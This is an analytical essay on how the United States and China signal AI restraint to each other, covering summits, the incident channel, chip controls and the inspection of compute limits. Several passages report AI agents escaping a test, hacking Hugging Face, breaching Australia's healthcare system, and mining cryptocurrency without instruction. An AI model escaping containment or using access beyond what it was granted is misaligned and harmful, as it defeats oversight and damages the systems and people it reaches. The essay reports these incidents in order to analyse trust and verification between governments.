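American and Chinese officials now doubt each other's offers on artificial intelligence (AI), much as Western officials once doubted Soviet arms offers. Both the Americans and the Chinese have explained their doubts publicly, so their beliefs are on record before anyone knows how the rivalry will end. An AI restraint signal is a step a state takes to try to show that it will limit the development or use of AI. Between 2023 and 2026 the two governments sent each other several such signals, most of them statements.

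### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their teams met in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it, according to a history of the talks by Fudan University in Shanghai. The Americans also raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry.

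No second round followed. A news analysis, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), reports that the Americans had wanted to focus on technical matters while the Chinese preferred a broader discussion. Seth Center, who led the American team, blamed China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy".

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi declared that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration did not show whether either leader was peaceful or expansionist, because any ruler wants to decide for himself whether to start a nuclear war. Neither government could check what software the other used in its nuclear forces.

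Four months earlier, Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China was applying linkage, but Xi could still join Biden's declaration without dropping his complaint about Taiwan because the declaration required so little of him.

### China's proposals for global rules

China has mostly proposed rules for every country rather than offering to limit itself first. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2026 China and 28 other countries formed the World Artificial Intelligence Co-operation Organisation, based in Shanghai. That month Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In October his foreign minister, Wang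 Yi, called for "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

China's proposals resemble Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which would have preserved the Soviet lead in tanks and troops. China has much less computing power than the United States, so rules that slowed the leader would help China catch up. An organisation in Shanghai also gives Beijing influence over the countries that join. China might sincerely want common rules for its own security, but it would also propose them if it wanted to expand.

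Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China is becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. He told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026) that Chinese officials are also more worried about losing control of AI. The first motive would disappear if China caught up, but the worry about losing control might grow because more capable systems would be harder to control.

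### The agreements of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). American officials hoped for a separate round before Xi came to Washington in September, but the two sides included AI in their trade negotiations instead. On 26 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed, as its seventh item, an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

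The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". The two announcements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that governments and companies had chosen "ceremony over action". Other analysts told CBS News that the summit's new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

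The incident channel had a practical purpose. That summer, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test at the American company OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Australia's healthcare system in June, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026). OpenAI did not discover that breach until August and told the Australian government in September.

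Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, asked what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website next. She wanted a channel through which each government could convince the other that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that such incidents are more dangerous when trust is low, because people cannot tell a fault from a deliberate act. The channel would work much better if the sender could attach evidence, such as the agent's activity logs, and had a record of admitting its own accidents.

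On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still said they had agreed to establish the incident channel.

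Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, so it could require much more restraint than the Lima declaration. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Keeping humans involved would give up some of that speed.

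No written statement after the talks included Trump and Xi's understanding that humans would stay in charge of military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An army could therefore claim to comply while a soldier approved hundreds of machine-chosen targets with one click.

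| AI restraint signal | Other conduct around that time |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | American limits on selling advanced chips to China |
| Lima declaration on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Chinese suspension of nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | American accusations that Chinese firms were copying AI models; Trump's refusal to slow AI |
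| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | A new American chip restriction, in force from the day of the summit |

Trump and Xi were personally warm in Shenzhen. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Reagan and Gorbachev also liked each other, but Reagan changed his mind about Soviet aims only after Gorbachev began to act. An assurance that depends on two men staying in office is also of little use for AI, which will still be here after they are gone.

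### Why each side doubts the other

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, reversed Reagan's proverb "trust, but verify" in September 2026, saying "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He argued that, unlike with Soviet missiles, it would be impossible to check whether China was keeping a promise about AI. He also said that Beijing had already rejected a slowdown.

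On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency also accused Chinese AI companies of theft, saying they had systematically extracted data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies do this through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal in the industry. The Los Angeles Times noted that such efforts suggest China wants the same capabilities it accuses the United States of recklessly developing.

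Some Americans also remember that in September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the agreement. Xi made that promise himself and still leads China, so whether he kept it is more direct evidence of his trustworthiness than Brezhnev's invasion of Afghanistan was of Gorbachev's.

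Chinese officials and commentators have their own complaints, starting with US restrictions on selling China the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, but he also wanted to end sales of chipmaking machines to China. Chinese state media called his proposal a ploy to hold China back. Beijing had often asked Washington to ease its chip controls before Beijing would talk about AI. Commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) believed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

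Trump gave Beijing further reasons for doubt. He called the growing fears about AI a "hoax" and repeatedly said that whoever wins AI wins. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in Shenzhen he told other leaders that it would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there.

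China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He was right that rivals can both prefer to keep humans in charge of their weapons, but Beijing cannot easily treat the chip rule as separate evidence, since it came from the same government in the same week and concerned the same technology.

The doubts officials voiced in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about technology: copied models, hacking, chips and the race for a lead. Reagan had asked Gorbachev to leave Afghanistan and free dissidents, but nobody in the September dispute seems to have suggested that freeing a Chinese dissident would make an AI offer believable. If American officials don't think they can learn much about China's plans for AI from its repression, easing that repression will not reassure them about AI.

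Chip controls and the copying of AI models are also much harder to give up first than Soviet censorship was. Washington would lose part of its lead by selling China its best chips, whether or not Beijing responded, and Chinese firms could fall further behind if they stopped copying American models. These steps are closer to arms cuts than to domestic reform, because their value depends heavily on what the rival does.

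A Chinese government adviser said Beijing might no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese companies had released impressive models since April. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested starting with farm trade, which is easier to agree on and could build trust. But a country that needs food will buy it whether or not it wants peace, so extra purchases would be weak evidence of how China would use AI.

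### A pledge, a law and a limit on computing power

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early attempt to apply signalling theory to AI. It distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly. A government can tie its own hands, for example with a public promise that would embarrass it if broken. It can bear a cost at the start that it will never recover, or a continuing cost, such as having to account for the use of its data centres. It can also bear a cost at first and recover it later, for example by investing in AI systems that are easier to understand.

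Their categories describe the costs well, but not which states would find those costs harder to bear. For example, a huge laboratory for testing AI would be expensive for any state, and an expansionist state might also want it to improve its weapons.

| AI restraint signal | What a rival can observe | What the state loses if the rival does not follow | What it reveals about foreign aims |
|---|---|---|---|
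| Declared pledge | The words, and sometimes a clear breach | Almost nothing until it has to change its behaviour | Very little |
| Law binding its own AI firms | The text, court cases, penalties and what firms publish | Little if the law prevents accidents at home; a possible lead if it slows the best models | Some, if the law also restrains work the state would want for use abroad |
| Inspected limit on computing power | Chips and power use at declared sites, but not secret ones | Possibly its lead | More, because inspection hurts a cheat more than an honest state |

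On 29 September 2026 Trump and six American companies signed a pledge, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In it, the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" introduce four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies on foreign investment, points out that no one can prove a breach of such wording. The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly. The accord would give Chinese officials no reason to expect an American company to stop a project it wanted to continue.

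A lasting law would be better evidence. Biden got voluntary promises from many of the same companies in 2023 and then issued an executive order, which Trump overrode after returning to office (Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but a foreign government would still want to know whether it covered military and intelligence agencies. If it did not, the state could restrain its companies in public while continuing the same work in secret.

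The argument that a government can safely reform at home before its rival does applies much better to product safety laws than to limits on how powerful models can be. A government that makes companies fix dangerous products protects its own citizens even if its rival does nothing. Forbidding companies to train more powerful models is also a domestic reform, but it works like an arms cut, because a rival that keeps training them can pull ahead.

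Computing power is easier to inspect than most other parts of AI because companies train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues identified six ways to check how a country uses such chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They thought these methods could eventually allow states to check compliance. But nobody had yet built or seriously tested many of the technologies, so Sacks was partly right in 2026, although "impossible" was too strong.

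A limit on computing power would favor one country or the other. One estimate puts China's computing power at a seventh of America's. If China has one unit and the United States seven, a ceiling of three units each would force the Americans to give up four while letting China triple its computing power. Freezing both at their current levels, or halving both, would preserve the American lead of seven to one. Each government could suspect the other of proposing whichever limit suited it.

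Secret data centres would also matter more as the limits tightened. At current levels, a hidden half-unit would add about 7 per cent to American computing power and 50 per cent to China's. If both countries were limited to one unit, the same half-unit would add 50 per cent to either country's total. A deep cut would therefore need much better inspection than a shallow one.

Agreeing to inspection would still be informative, as it was with the missile treaty. Refusing would be less informative, because a company that has just accused Chinese firms of copying its models will not want Chinese inspectors in its data centres, even if it is keeping every promise.

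### How much inspectors would leave to trust

One reason to look at a government's wider conduct is that inspectors would miss some violations of an AI agreement. A missile requires a factory, test flights and a launcher, whereas a finished AI model is a file that someone can copy to another site. An army can also give a commercial model a new task without building anything an inspector could count, and better software can get more out of the same chips. A government that relies on its rival's restraint therefore has to judge what the rival would do when inspectors can't see it.

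Suppose a government will accept at most a 10 per cent chance that its rival cheats without getting caught. The less likely it thinks the rival is to cheat, the smaller the share of violations its inspectors need to catch.

| Estimated chance that the rival tries to cheat | Share of violations inspectors must catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | None |

This is a simplification, because good inspectors would also discourage cheating. But it shows how conduct that reassures a rival could make imperfect inspection good enough. If the best available methods caught 60 per cent of violations, the government would reject an agreement with the first two rivals in the table and accept one with the other two.

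A state with its own reasons to restrain AI at home can also do so before its rival trusts it, and China has several such reasons. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba revealed that one of its agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to. In March 2026 the authorities warned that a popular agent could leak data and banned state employees from using it. Xue Lan, who heads the government's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement, and China could make that a law without waiting for the United States.

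### Reasons to discount rules at home

Some Chinese AI rules are designed to protect the Communist Party as much as the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer text- or image-generating AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". This rule shows that the party wants to control what citizens read. In an essay of September 2026, Chen Yixin, the intelligence chief, worried about runaway AI but also accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours.

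An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's essay reflected what Chinese leaders really thought about the risks. But a party that fears for its power would restrain AI at home whether or not it wanted to use AI against other countries. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, accepted that Chinese leaders would not want an uncontrollable AI undermining their rule, but he thought it "a huge leap" to conclude that they would see this as an international problem requiring negotiation, especially while China was behind.

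Remler's objection is strong against any broad claim that Beijing has peaceful aims, but some agreements don't depend on that claim. If both governments fear losing control of an AI system, each has a selfish reason not to release it. That fear would not stop either government from launching cyberattacks with a system it can control.

Better inspection might also make wider conduct unimportant. Inspections under the missile treaty reduced the American need to trust Moscow. If devices on every large cluster of chips could reliably show what the chips were doing, Washington would have less reason to care how Beijing treated its press. That is a reasonable hope, but the technology is not ready, and the devices would not monitor chips that inspectors did not know about.

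Another objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing is offering anything on the scale of Gorbachev's elections or his restraint in Eastern Europe. In the autumn of 2026, they offered each other more meetings, a communication channel and methods for testing AI. If wider conduct has to change as much as it did in the Soviet Union before it builds trust, it will not help with AI soon. McManus and her coauthors hope that domestic change might one day help the United States and China, but none of their historical cases involves AI.

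The United States has particular trouble making commitments that last. A Chinese official who believed an American promise in 2024 would have seen a new president revoke Biden's executive order on AI the next year. China changes leaders less often, but no voters, independent courts or opposition party can stop its leader from breaking a promise.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

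Conduct related to AI may persuade a rival more easily than general political reform. The most useful conduct would show outsiders how a state and its companies behave when AI goes wrong, and would be awkward for a state with a secret programme. Publishing incidents, protecting whistleblowers and admitting outside evaluators all do both to some extent.

Publishing incidents is the easiest of these to begin. A government could require its companies to report serious failures, then release the reports after removing details that would help attackers. The reports would be most convincing if they revealed embarrassing failures that nobody else had found. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from its victim, and it took about two months to notice the breach in Australia. A slow report may therefore mean that a company did not know about a failure, rather than that it was hiding one. Foreign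 governments would also remain unsure what the reports left out, as they were after the Soviet account of Chernobyl.

Publishing reports of AI incidents could make the new channel between Washington and Beijing more useful. If a government had regularly admitted that its companies' AI agents had escaped, its rival would have more reason to believe the next such message. But a hostile government could build the same record by reporting minor accidents and then lie about a serious attack. This would be harder if the reports included logs that foreign experts could examine.

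Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites and official reports miss, as the defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Baker and his coauthors list whistleblower programmes among their methods for checking AI agreements. In September 2025 California passed a law protecting employees of large AI companies who report serious dangers, but laws like this cover reports to a country's own authorities, not to a rival government. An American who told Beijing about a secret military project would probably go to prison, as would a Chinese engineer who told Washington. To reassure a rival, an agreement would have to let employees report breaches to an international body.

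Outside evaluators could give the most direct evidence, because they would examine the models themselves. In the White House accord, the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm if something went wrong. Sanger traces the idea to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visit nuclear sites. But evaluators chosen by American companies would give Beijing much weaker evidence than international inspectors would. They could help Americans judge a company while telling foreigners nothing about secret government work.

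Chinese evaluators would face resistance, since American officials already allege that China sends spies to unofficial AI talks between academics and retired officials. Experts from a third country might be more acceptable, particularly if they tested models on the company's premises and published only the results. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods would be a much smaller step, because a government can explain how it tests models without showing anyone the models.

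No study appears to test whether any of these measures makes a foreign government more willing to rely on an AI agreement. Models and survey experiments on reassurance do not show how Chinese officials would respond to published American incident reports, or how Americans would respond to a Chinese whistleblower law. Researchers could ask experts in both countries how likely the other country is to keep an AI agreement, then ask them again after one government introduces such a measure.
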